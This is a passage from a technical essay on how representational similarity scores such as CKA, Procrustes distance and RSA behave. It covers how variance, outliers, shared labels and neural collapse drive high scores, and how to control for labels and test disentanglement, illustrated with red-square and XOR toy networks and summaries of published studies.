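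2. Compute YᵀX, the same table of covariances that CKA uses.
3. Find the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of this table. Each one measures how strongly the two layers covary along a matched pair of directions.
4. Add them up and subtract:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}^2=\min_R\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^2=2-2\sum_i\sigma_i$$

where R ranges over rotations and reflections. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the *squares* of these same singular values. Squaring makes large values count for more and small ones for less, and this accounts for most of the difference between the two measures.

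The sum Σσᵢ also has its own name, normalised Bures similarity (NBS). It runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 for a perfect match. Cloos and colleagues derived what happens to it and to CKA when they take a layer and replace its k-th principal component with unrelated noise of equal variance. If λᵢ is the size of component i, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

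NBS falls by the component's share of the variance, while the fall in CKA depends on the square of its size. Cloos and colleagues replaced components in five sets of brain recordings and found that the formulas fitted well. They also use a third version, the angular Procrustes score, which is 1 − (2/π)·arccos(NBS). For a layer with just two components, the formulas give:

| Variance share of the replaced component | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
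|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.941 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last column looks by far the most sensitive partly because the arccosine stretches the scale near 1. This changes the units but not which of two pairs scores higher. The same applies to "angular CKA", which some papers recommend for its greater sensitivity to small components.

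CKA and NBS can rank pairs of layers in opposite orders. In the earlier example, where one layer lacks a hundred small directions that together hold half of the other layer's variance, CKA is 0.995 and NBS is 0.71. In the table above, where one layer lacks a single direction that holds 10% of the variance, CKA is 0.988 and NBS is 0.90. CKA is higher for the first pair, although five times as much of the variance is missing. NBS is higher for the second pair, which seems more reasonable for almost any question about what a layer contains.

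However, Procrustes distance does not fix the problem in the XOR example. On the angular scale, the layer with only the label scores 0.73 against C1, and the layer with both components scores 0.27 against C0. The corresponding CKA scores were 0.990 and 0.140. The Procrustes scores are less extreme, but the layer without the components still scores much higher.

### What a score has captured by the time it is high

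Cloos and colleagues also recorded the order in which their optimised data came to predict the principal components of the brain recordings. At regular points during optimisation, they used linear regression to check how well the data predicted each component.

The largest component always became predictable first, at a low score. The smaller components became predictable only at scores much closer to 1 when CKA was optimised than when the angular Procrustes score was. When random numbers with the same variance along each component replaced the recordings, the components became predictable at nearly the same scores. So the score at which a component becomes predictable depends mostly on its variance and little on what it encodes.

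No value of any measure counted as "good" in every dataset. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for a decoder to recover most of the task information in one dataset, but another needed more than 0.8. Cloos and colleagues also optimised CKA and the angular Procrustes score together towards different targets, using a single dataset. A high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but the Procrustes score could still vary widely when CKA was high. This is consistent with Harvey and colleagues' theorem that a small Procrustes distance limits how much linear readouts can differ on average.

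The method of Cloos and colleagues could provide a reference score for each comparison. A researcher would start from random noise, optimise it to increase its CKA with the component-supervised layer, and record the score at which a probe can first decode shape. If that happens only at 0.97, a score of 0.90 for the label-only network is poor evidence that it encodes shape. The reference score is approximate, because gradient descent fits some directions before others (a limitation that Cloos and colleagues acknowledge) and because the label-only network wasn't trained to maximise CKA. It is still better than a cut-off taken from another paper.

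### When a few inputs supply the variance

High variance can also come from a handful of unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a layer X and make a copy in which some of the inputs have moved a distance c in one direction. They prove that as c grows, the CKA between X and its copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert\text{mean of the unmoved inputs}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{D}$$

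where ρ is the fraction of inputs that did not move and D is the effective dimension of X, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². This limit is the same as the CKA between X and a layer that contains nothing except the split between moved and unmoved inputs, because the split eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy.

If a layer encodes redness and squareness equally, moving the red squares far away lowers CKA from 1 to 0.354, the same score given earlier for a layer that contains only the label. But the move need not make redness or squareness harder to decode. Davari and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. They also show that the direction can be chosen so that the same linear classifier still separates the two groups with the same margin.

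A single outlier in one of two otherwise identical representations can bring their CKA close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 10 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the average, CKA approaches about 0.0003 as the outlier moves further away. The outlier has to be extreme, though, since CKA falls to 0.71 only when it lies about 56 times as far out as a typical input.

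An outlier that both networks share raises the score instead, which is more worrying for anyone interpreting a high score. If two layers are unrelated on 9,999 inputs but both place the remaining input 100 times as far out as usual, their CKA is about 0.91. Shuffling the inputs does not expose the problem, because almost all the shuffled scores would be near 0, making 0.91 look highly significant.

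Researchers found that many of the later layers in very wide or deep networks had high CKA with one another, which appears as a bright block in a grid of layer scores. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced these blocks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. The high scores were calculated correctly, but readers could learn very little from them about how those layers represented the other inputs.

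Debiased CKA removes the effect of a single outlier in a direction that no other input shares, because that outlier affects only the diagonal of the similarity table, which debiased CKA sets to zero. It doesn't remove the effect of several outliers in the same direction, because their similarities to one another are off the diagonal. Outliers with similar characteristics probably do share a direction. Recomputing the score without the 1% of inputs whose centred activation vectors are longest in either network is a simple way to check for this. If the score changes a lot, those inputs largely determined it.

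Davari and colleagues also report an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers the CKA between networks without substantially changing what the networks do. This does not show how often ordinary training produces such cases. The dominant inputs are better evidence of that, because nobody introduced them deliberately.

### Would a different score be enough?

Later work has mostly supported Ding and colleagues' preference for Procrustes distance over CKA, and Cloos and colleagues explained it with a derivation. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful that changing the measure will solve the problem. They note that different measures often lead to the same conclusions, and their own RSA results barely changed when they used cosine distance, which depends less obviously on variance.

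Ignoring variance altogether can also mislead. A network with two yes-or-no outputs needs at most two directions in its last hidden layer, so the others are irrelevant to its behaviour. A measure that counts all directions equally, as plain CCA does, would mostly compare these irrelevant directions. This probably explains why projection-weighted CCA showed so much difference between seeds.

Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that comparing representations is useless. The features with the most variance affect what the network outputs, and the two-feature network resembled the easy-feature network because they shared a computation. On this view, unless a few inputs or a common label produced the score, a high CKA is decent evidence that two networks share their dominant features, but it doesn't show what else either network has learned.

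They think the main difficulty is knowing which low-variance features to look for. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose their targets with tools such as principal component analysis, which favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. The difficulty is serious for brains and large language models, because nobody has a complete list of the features they use. It is much less serious for the red-square networks, because the researcher defined colour and shape before training and can look for each of them directly, however little variance it has.

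## High scores produced by the shared label

Every label-only network has to compute the label, and so does a component-supervised network that outputs it. If the label is the highest-variance direction in both layers, it can produce a high score by itself, as it did for L0 and C1 in the XOR example. The label's variance was an assumption in that example. In a trained network, this variance depends on how far apart training pushes the classes and how much variation remains within each class.

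### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied image classifiers that continued training after they already got essentially every training image right. They trained 480 networks from three families of architecture on seven standard datasets, and found a common pattern in the last hidden layer that they call neural collapse:

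- The activations for images of one class move towards the class mean, until the variation within the class is negligible.
- The class means end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

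With two classes the cosine is −1, because any two points lie in opposite directions from their midpoint. The second finding therefore adds nothing for a binary label. The first finding matters because, once the variation within classes has gone, all the variance lies along the line through the two means, and the layer holds one yes-or-no value per image.

Two fully collapsed networks have a CKA of exactly 1 on images that both classify correctly. Each layer maps these images to two points, one per class, and any two points can be rotated and rescaled onto any other two. The score would be 1 even if one network recognised squares and the other counted red pixels.

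Training approaches full collapse as a limit, and Papyan and colleagues measured it on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on new images. They measured collapse as the average squared distance of images from their class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Larger training sets led to less collapse on training images and more on new ones. This is a reason to compute similarity scores on images that neither network trained on, where more of the variation within classes remains. Using an earlier layer may help less than expected, because Hui and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of some collapse there.

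The surviving variation can be very informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the pair labels alone. The last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. To measure this, they used a clustering algorithm to split each pair in two without the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting groups. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The finer structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

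So a label can dominate a layer's variance while the layer keeps distinctions that the label doesn't make, as in L1 of the XOR example. Neural collapse is therefore not evidence that a network discarded the component features, or that it kept them. Airplanes and dogs look so different that a network may separate them easily, but telling a blue square from a blue circle could take computation that training on the red-square label doesn't reward.

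### Between-class and within-class similarity

One can split CKA into a part that comes from the label and a part that comes from everything else. Take the centred activation matrix X and write it as M + W. Row i of M is the mean activation vector of all inputs with the same label as input i, and row i of W is what remains. Do the same for Y. Within a class, the rows of M are all equal and the rows of W add up to zero, so the M of one network never covaries with the W of the other:

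$$Y^{\top}X = M_Y^{\top}M_X + W_Y^{\top}W_X$$

The first term is the between-class part and the second is the within-class part. For a binary label, M has only one direction, and both networks have the same pattern along it. If the variation within classes is also at right angles to that direction in each layer, CKA becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{1+r_X\,r_Y\,\mathrm{CKA}(W_X,W_Y)}{\sqrt{1+r_X^2}\,\sqrt{1+r_Y^2}},\qquad r=\frac{\lVert W^{\top}W\rVert_F}{\lVert M^{\top}M\rVert_F}$$

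The 1 in the numerator comes from the label, since both networks separate the classes. Any other similarity between them enters through CKA(W_X, W_Y), which is multiplied by r².

The ratio r equals the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance and by √D, where D is the effective dimension of W. It is usually small, even in a layer with plenty of variation within classes, because the label's variance lies in one direction while the rest is spread over many directions with little variance each, which add little to CKA. The table assumes D = 10 and the same label share in both layers.

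| Label's share of the variance | CKA if the within-class parts are unrelated | CKA if the within-class parts score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 75% | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.955 |
| 25% | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.110 | 0.555 |

If the label accounts for half of the variance in each layer, two networks whose representations are otherwise unrelated score 0.909. If the rest of their representations matched completely, the score would rise by only 0.09. The label's share must be much lower than half before the score mainly reflects variation within classes.

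A binary label is the worst case for a given share of the variance. Ten equally spaced classes spread the same variance over nine directions, which makes r three times as large. Results on ten-class or thousand-class datasets may therefore understate the problem for labels like "red square".

### The test on dog breeds

*Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), a short ICLR workshop paper, claims that CKA in general mixes agreement on categories with agreement on individual inputs. The paper argues that when the images span many categories, agreement on categories dominates the score, so CKA mostly measures shared competence at the task.

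Its evidence comes from a competition at the workshop that used about 141 pretrained vision models. In one track, entrants had to find 1,000 images on which the models' average pairwise CKA was as low as possible. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, starts from the split into M and W. If all the images belong to one class, every row of M is the same and centring removes it, which leaves only W. The team therefore used only 6,250 ImageNet pictures of 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid, and searched for the 1,000 that gave the lowest CKA among 25 of the models. The average CKA on these pictures was 0.446 across the competition's full set of models.

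The argument is more convincing than the test. Because the team selected the pictures to lower CKA, 0.446 is not the score for ordinary pictures of dogs. The entry gives no result for the same search on mixed categories, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from restricting the images to dogs. The paper also says that this restriction "removes the categorical signal entirely", which can't be right for ImageNet classifiers. Each breed is a separate class in ImageNet, so these models learned to tell breeds apart, and agreement on breeds can still raise their CKA.

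The goal of the other track was to choose the 20 models with the highest average CKA. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the same team won with small convolutional networks, which scored 0.759 against 0.556 for the baseline entry. *Dogs aren't Cars* attributes this to limited capacity, because small models can learn little beyond what the task requires and so end up alike. That is plausible, but the models also share a broad type of architecture, and the competition entry does not split their scores into between-class and within-class parts. The competition entries were only lightly reviewed, according to the Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports*. The derivation above does not depend on any of these results, and anyone with two trained classifiers can measure r directly.

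### Different features, same arrangement

Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem with RSA. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of networks that provably rely on different features, then measured their similarity with RSA.

One VGG-16, a standard image network, was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Others were trained on copies of the images with a single added pixel whose location indicated the class. The ordinary network ignored the pixel. The other networks classified perfectly when the pixel was present and fell to about chance when it was missing, so they had almost certainly learned to rely on it.

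The researchers also varied the pixels' positions across three conditions. In the first, classes that the ordinary network placed close together had pixels that were close together. In the second, the pixel distances were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances. In the third, classes that the network placed close together had pixels that were far apart. The researchers compared the networks' last convolutional layers on images that contained the pixel. In the first condition, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower in the other two conditions. On images without the pixel, the scores were low in all three conditions.

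Dujmović and colleagues call the high score a mimic effect and its dependence on the test images a modulation effect. They found both effects again when they compared networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied entirely on a small patch matched the recordings as well as a normally trained network did, if the patch locations followed the arrangement of the recordings.

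The researchers' last study suggests that a shortcut can produce a high score without being so carefully arranged. They placed the pixels according to a simple hierarchy, with animate categories on one side of the image, inanimate ones on the other, and faces and bodies grouped within the animate side. A network trained on these pixels matched human brain responses as well as an ordinary network did, while one trained on randomly placed pixels scored lower. Many features of natural images probably follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs in colour and texture as well as in shape. The researchers acknowledge that they inserted the confounds by hand, and that their results don't show whether confounds produced the high scores in published work.

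The pixel networks shared a label and all separated the same ten classes, but only those with the right distances between classes scored near the ceiling. With a binary label, there is only one distance between classes, so any shortcut that separates them automatically has the right arrangement. A red-square network that counts pixels can therefore show the mimic effect without a coincidental match in class distances.

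### How well the scores separate networks with different shortcuts

The shortcut test in *ReSi* compares networks trained on the same labels, but with an artificial feature that predicts the label more reliably for some networks than for others. In the training data, this feature is always correct for one group of networks, random for another, and correct on a fixed percentage of examples for the rest. In the test set, it is random for all networks.

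*ReSi* uses the area under a precision-recall curve to measure how well a score separates the groups. The area is 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every cross-group pair. If there were four groups, random scores would give about 0.21. The table shows one dataset and architecture from each domain: GraphSAGE on a graph built from Flickr, BERT on film-review sentences, and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet.

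| Score | Graph | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

CKA and RSA separate the groups perfectly in two of the three cases, but much of this success in detecting shortcuts probably comes from the feature being random in the test set. When the feature points to the wrong label, a network that relies on it will put the image in a different class from a network that ignores it, which lowers the between-class part of the score. The networks' outputs would reveal this difference without any similarity score. On images where the shortcut and the label agree, as they do in the training set, the between-class parts would match again.

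None of the scores does well on the language task, the only one of the three with a binary label (positive or negative sentiment). That fits the calculation above, but BERT also differs from the other two networks in its pretraining and inputs, so the label may not be the reason.

A result of 1.00 also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't provide a cut-off for a researcher who has one label-only network and no comparison groups.

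### Comparing inputs that share a label

A label-controlled score removes the label's contribution before comparing the layers, or compares only inputs that have the same label. The second option needs no model of how the label affects the activations:

1. Choose one label value and keep only the inputs that have it. Leave out those that either network misclassifies.
2. Subtract each unit's mean again, this time over the remaining inputs.
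3. Compute debiased CKA or RSA on these inputs, along with the untrained and shuffled baselines.
4. Repeat for the other label value, and report the two scores separately.

In the XOR example, L0 has no variation left after step 2, so it can no longer score highly by separating the classes. However, a and b are equal when y = +1 and opposite when y = −1, so within either class, a layer that encodes only a has a CKA of 1 with a layer that encodes both. The comparison can therefore detect some component information, but it cannot distinguish one component from two.

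If the label is a AND b, the components don't vary in the positive class, so a score on this class can reflect only other properties, such as size or position. The negative class contains the other three combinations, in which a and b have a correlation of −1/2. Each component predicts a quarter of the other's variance, so the score understates the loss when a layer lacks one of them. If a layer encodes only a, its score with C0 is 0.79 in the negative class, compared with 0.71 on all four combinations.

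The red-square task is slightly kinder. Among the eight kinds of image labelled "no", redness and squareness have a correlation of −1/3, and all three colours and all three shapes still occur. The "yes" images are all red squares, so they offer no evidence about the components, but they make a useful baseline. If two networks agree as closely on these images as they do on the others, their agreement on size, position and background may explain both scores. (Use equal numbers of inputs for the two scores, and check that the layers have a similar effective dimension in both classes.)

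### Subtracting the label from both layers

Regressing out the label keeps all the inputs. For a label with a few distinct values, the regression amounts to subtracting class means:

1. For each network, compute the mean activation vector of the inputs with each label value.
2. Subtract from every row the mean vector for that input's label. The result is W.
3. Compute the score between W_X and W_Y.
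4. For a shuffled baseline, exchange rows only among inputs that share a label.

Subtraction works better for XOR than comparing within one label value, because it leaves a and b intact and uncorrelated. A layer that encodes only a then scores 0.71 with C0 instead of 1.

When the label correlates with its components, as under AND, subtraction also removes the variance they share. In the balanced red-square task, it removes a quarter of the variance of redness and a quarter of the variance of squareness, and the remainders have a correlation of −1/3. Analyzing the activations cannot determine whether the lost part belonged to the label or to redness, because the two vary together on those inputs. A low score after subtraction is therefore weaker evidence against shared components than the same score would be under XOR.

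Subtracting the means can also leave traces of the label. Suppose both networks place large red squares far from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and small ones close to it. The class means don't capture this difference in confidence, so it remains in W and can raise the score. To check for this, one can also regress each network's raw label output, before any threshold, out of its activations. This only works for networks that output the label, and it may remove still more of the components.

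Images that both networks misclassify can also produce a high CKA by themselves, because they become shared outliers when the class means are subtracted. A red square classified as "no", for example, lies near the mean for "no", so subtracting the mean for "yes" leaves it far from everything else. It is safest to drop these images and report how many there were.

The variance weights still apply after the label is removed, so colour may then dominate W and leave the score almost as insensitive to shape as before.

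### Adjusting for the similarity of the inputs

Two layers can also agree because both preserve similarities that were already present in the images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this contribution from the tables of input similarities, not from the activations:

1. Compute the table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs, and the corresponding tables K_X and K_Y for the two layers. For linear CKA, the similarities are dot products.
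2. Regress the entries of K_X on the entries of K⁰, and subtract the fitted part. With α as the regression coefficient, this leaves K_X − αK⁰. Do the same for K_Y.
3. For CKA, set any negative eigenvalues of the new tables to zero and rescale, since CKA expects tables that real activations could have produced. RSA doesn't need this step.
4. Compute CKA or RSA from the adjusted tables.

Cui and colleagues illustrate the effect with the first layer of ResNet-18 on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99. A network pretrained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have been much more similar than the first pair. After the adjustment, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72.

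A larger test measured how often a network trained on CIFAR-10 was significantly more similar to the ImageNet network than randomised networks were to each other. The percentages below are for 50 CIFAR-10 networks, with randomised networks made by adding strong noise to the weights.

| Block of the network | CKA | Adjusted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
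| 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% |

The adjustment helps a lot in the early and middle blocks but not in the last four. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later blocks may really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also note that their method assumes input similarity adds linearly to the layer's similarities, which may fail in deep layers. Regressing out the previous layer's table helped in those layers, but it discards information from all the earlier layers.

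The adjustment does not remove the label's effect. Under XOR, inputs with the same label need not look alike, so K⁰ would not be expected to contain the label's pattern, and L0 and C1 would keep a high score. For the red-square images, the adjustment could remove too much. A red square and a red circle share many pixel values, so subtracting pixel similarity removes some of the evidence that a layer encodes colour. The evidence for shape is probably reduced less when position varies, since two squares in different corners share few pixels.

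The same steps can remove the label's effect if K⁰ is a table of label similarities, with a high value for pairs that share a label and a low value for the rest. This is useful for RSA, where a researcher may have only the distance tables. When the activations are available, subtracting class means is more thorough because it also removes the products of M and W from the similarity table, which a single regression on label similarity can leave behind.

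Any of these adjustments should also be applied to the baselines. A network trained to count red pixels still separates a large red circle from a blue one after its label is controlled for, so its label-controlled score with a network that encodes colour may remain substantial.

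## Whether the components are encoded separately

Removing the label from a comparison makes a high score better evidence that both networks encode colour and shape. It doesn't show that the label-only network encodes them separately, and researchers use "separately" in at least three senses:

- **Own units.** Some units respond only to colour and others only to shape.
- **Right angles.** Changing the colour moves the layer's activations in one direction, and changing the shape moves them at right angles to it. Both movements may involve every unit.
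- **Transferable readout.** A linear readout that learns shape from some combinations of colour and shape also works on combinations it did not learn from. If it learns from red and green objects, for instance, it still recognises a blue square.

The word "disentangled" is used in more than one sense. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) uses it for components encoded along directions at right angles, even if every unit responds to several of them. Many standard measures of disentanglement instead give higher scores to layers in which each component has its own unit.

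### Five layers that contain both components

Let a and b be the independent ±1 components from the XOR example. A linear probe trained on all four input types decodes both components perfectly from each layer below.

| Layer | Own units | Right angles | Transferable readout | CKA with (a, b) | Mean canonical correlation with (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
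| ((a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2) | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (a, a+0.1b) | Only for a | No, 45° | Yes, without noise | 0.71 | 1 |
| One unit per input type | No | Yes, on average | No | 0.816 | 1 |
| (√10·ab, a, b) | Yes | Yes, on average | No | 0.140 | 1 |

The second layer is a rotation of the first. Its first unit is √2 when both components are +1, −√2 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ, so it correlates at 0.71 with each component and doesn't encode either one alone. Adding the two units and dividing by √2 still recovers a. Flipping a changes both units by the same amount, and flipping b changes them by opposite amounts, so the two changes are still at right angles.

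CKA ignores rotation, so it gives this pair a perfect score. The score hides only whether each component has its own unit, because rotation preserves linear decodability and the angles between directions. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the usual reason for accepting this, which is that researchers often care more about distances and angles between responses than about what individual units do. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) points out that the transformations a comparison ignores reflect assumptions about which content is meaningful. Rotation does matter to a researcher who wants to remove shape information by switching off a few units.

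CCA hides more. In (a, a+0.1b), b is recoverable by subtracting the first unit from the second and multiplying by 10, so both canonical correlations with (a, b) are 1. But flipping a now moves both units while flipping b moves only the second, and the angle between the two movements is 45°. The readout for b also magnifies independent noise in the units about 14 times. CKA does register a difference:

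$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1+1+0.1^2}{\sqrt2\times\sqrt{1+1+1+1.01^2}}=0.709$$

It would be a mistake to credit CKA with detecting the skew, though. A layer that contains only a scores 0.707 against (a, b), almost the same, because b accounts for just 0.5% of the variance in the skewed layer. (SVCCA's 99% rule drops one direction from the skewed layer, and the score is still 1 if the divisor is the number of directions retained.)

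To isolate the angle, suppose a and b have equal variance but their directions meet at an angle θ. CKA with (a, b) is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\cos^2\theta}}$$

which gives 0.894 at 60°, 0.816 at 45° and 0.756 at 30°. A layer that keeps a and b at right angles but gives b only 17% as much variance as a also scores 0.816. So does the layer with one unit per input type. A CKA of 0.816 could therefore mean skewed directions, unequal variances or a separate unit for every combination, and only the last of these prevents a readout from transferring.

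If a readout for a is trained on three of the four input types, leaving out the one where both components are −1, the unit for the omitted type is never active during training. A lightly penalised readout therefore gives that unit zero weight, and for that type it predicts only its constant term, +0.33, although a is −1.

The last layer in the table, called L1 in the XOR example, shows that giving a component its own unit is not enough either. The second unit carries only a, yet the same training procedure produces a prediction of +0.90 for the missing type, which has the wrong sign. In the three training types, the label ab partly predicts a, and its high variance lets the readout use it with a small weight. In the fourth type, the label predicts the wrong value of a. The readout would get the sign right if the label's variance were below 0.5 instead of 10. This failure is most likely in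 late layers of label-only networks, which tend to give the label high variance.

### When training separates the components

The strongest guarantees are for networks that learn many tasks at once. In Vafidis and colleagues' set-up, the components are the D coordinates of a hidden point. The network receives noisy observations of the point over time, passed through a fixed nonlinear map. Each of its N outputs indicates which side of a different straight boundary the point lies on.

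Vafidis and colleagues prove that if all N outputs give the correct probabilities, the network must encode its best estimate of the point. The proof requires noise in the observations, at least as many tasks as coordinates (N ≥ D), and boundaries whose directions span all D dimensions. If the output function is roughly sigmoid, the estimate is also linearly decodable. The guarantee of right angles holds only as the number of random boundaries becomes much larger than D.

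Noise makes the correct probability depend on a point's distance from the boundary. A point close to a boundary could easily be on either side, so its correct probability is near 0.5, while a distant point's is near 0 or 1. A network that outputs correct probabilities has therefore computed the point's distance from each boundary, and enough of these distances determine its position. Without noise, every correct probability is exactly 0 or 1, regardless of distance.

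In the experiments, a linear decoder trained on three quadrants of a two-dimensional space also worked in the fourth. Its median r² there was 0.96 across five recurrent networks, compared with 0.97 for decoders trained on all four quadrants. Decoders transferred poorly when networks were trained on fewer tasks than there were coordinates. The decoders for the two coordinates became nearly orthogonal in recurrent networks only when there were many more tasks than coordinates, but in GPT-2 transformers an equal number was enough. Individual units in both kinds of network responded to both coordinates, so the coordinates could have nearly orthogonal, transferable decoders even though neither had its own units.

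A label-only network has one task and at least two components, so it fails the condition N ≥ D. Its label provides at most the image's distance from a single boundary. The XOR label has the further problem that no straight line separates its two values. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a label-only network might still encode the components separately, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

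Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, compared networks trained on one task with networks trained on ten. The ten-task networks had a shared encoder and a separate output network for each task. The images came from three synthetic datasets with known factors such as shape, size and position, and each task was to predict the output of a random nonlinear function of those factors.

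The table gives two of their measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness is high if a single unit carries most of the information about each factor. Informativeness is high if a regression predicts the factors well from the layer. The one-task column shows the average over the ten tasks.

| Measure | Images | Untrained | One task | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | dSprites | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
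| Completeness | Shapes3D | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Completeness | MPI3D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | dSprites | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Informativeness | Shapes3D | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Informativeness | MPI3D | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Maziarka and colleagues conclude that disentanglement appears naturally in multi-task training. Training on more tasks clearly increased it, but completeness never exceeded 0.14 even with ten tasks, so most factors remained spread over many units. Low completeness isn't evidence against factors being encoded at right angles or having transferable readouts, because a layer with both properties would still score low if the factor directions were rotated away from individual units. Part of the gain came from giving each task its own output network, since completeness was only 0.05 or 0.06 when all ten tasks shared one.

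The informativeness rows are more worrying for label-only networks. On two of the three image sets, the factors were less recoverable from a network trained on one task than from an untrained one. Decoders also reconstructed the images less accurately from a one-task encoder than from an untrained one, on all three sets. These tasks were regressions that depended on all the factors. Predicting a yes-or-no label takes less information, so I expect a network trained on such a label to discard at least as much.

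Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, get a network to encode components in separate units through the design of its second-to-last layer. They divide that layer's units into groups. Within each group, the unit with the largest input outputs 1 and the rest output 0. For the red-square images, the matching design would have two groups of three units.

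They prove that each group then encodes exactly one component, and each unit exactly one of its values, under these conditions:

- The number of groups equals the number of components, and each group has one unit per value. (The proof covers components that all have the same number of values.)
- The network predicts the correct probabilities for every combination of values.
- The tasks are linear in the component values and varied enough to determine all of them, which takes about as many tasks as there are values in total.

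Training often failed to reach the second condition. With five components of five values each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and in all three, each value had its own unit. With 20 tasks, three of five runs succeeded. With fewer than 20, including a single task, training did not reach optimal performance. Training could still succeed when groups had more units than necessary. With ten units per group and 50 tasks, four of five runs succeeded, and several units sometimes represented the same value. When ordinary softmax units replaced the strict winner-take-all rule, the outputs were too blurred to identify the components.

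Gutheil and colleagues also tested transfer. They trained a small network to perform a new task from the bottleneck, leaving one pair of component values out of the training data. After 100 examples, it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 98.7% of the time on the missing pair. A network that learned from the scrambled input reached 91.7% after 4,400 examples. The encoder had probably already been trained on the missing pair, so this is evidence for a transferable readout, not for an encoder that handles new combinations.

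This kind of bottleneck would make a good component-supervised network, because the researcher would know which unit stands for which value. It doesn't help much with an ordinary label-only network, which has neither the groups nor the tasks.

### Scores that compare individual units

Anyone who needs to know about own units has to use a score that rotation changes. The simplest one pairs up units:

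1. Correlate every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, across the inputs.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible.
3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

The order of the units doesn't affect this score, but rotation does. The score is 0.71 for (a, b) and its rotated version, whereas CKA was 1. It is 0.55 for (a, b) and (a, a+0.1b), because the second pair of units, b and a+0.1b, has a correlation of only 0.10.

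In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues applied this kind of matching to four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some first-layer units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, while the best match for others had a correlation of about 0.3. Matches were worst in the middle layers. Groups of units in different networks often spanned similar subspaces, but the individual units within them differed, much as in the rotated example.

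One-to-one pairing fails when layers have different numbers of units for the same feature. Li and colleagues suggest that if one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, the sixth would have to pair with something almost unrelated. They also tried letting several units share a partner, which solves this problem but makes the result depend on which network supplies the units to be matched.

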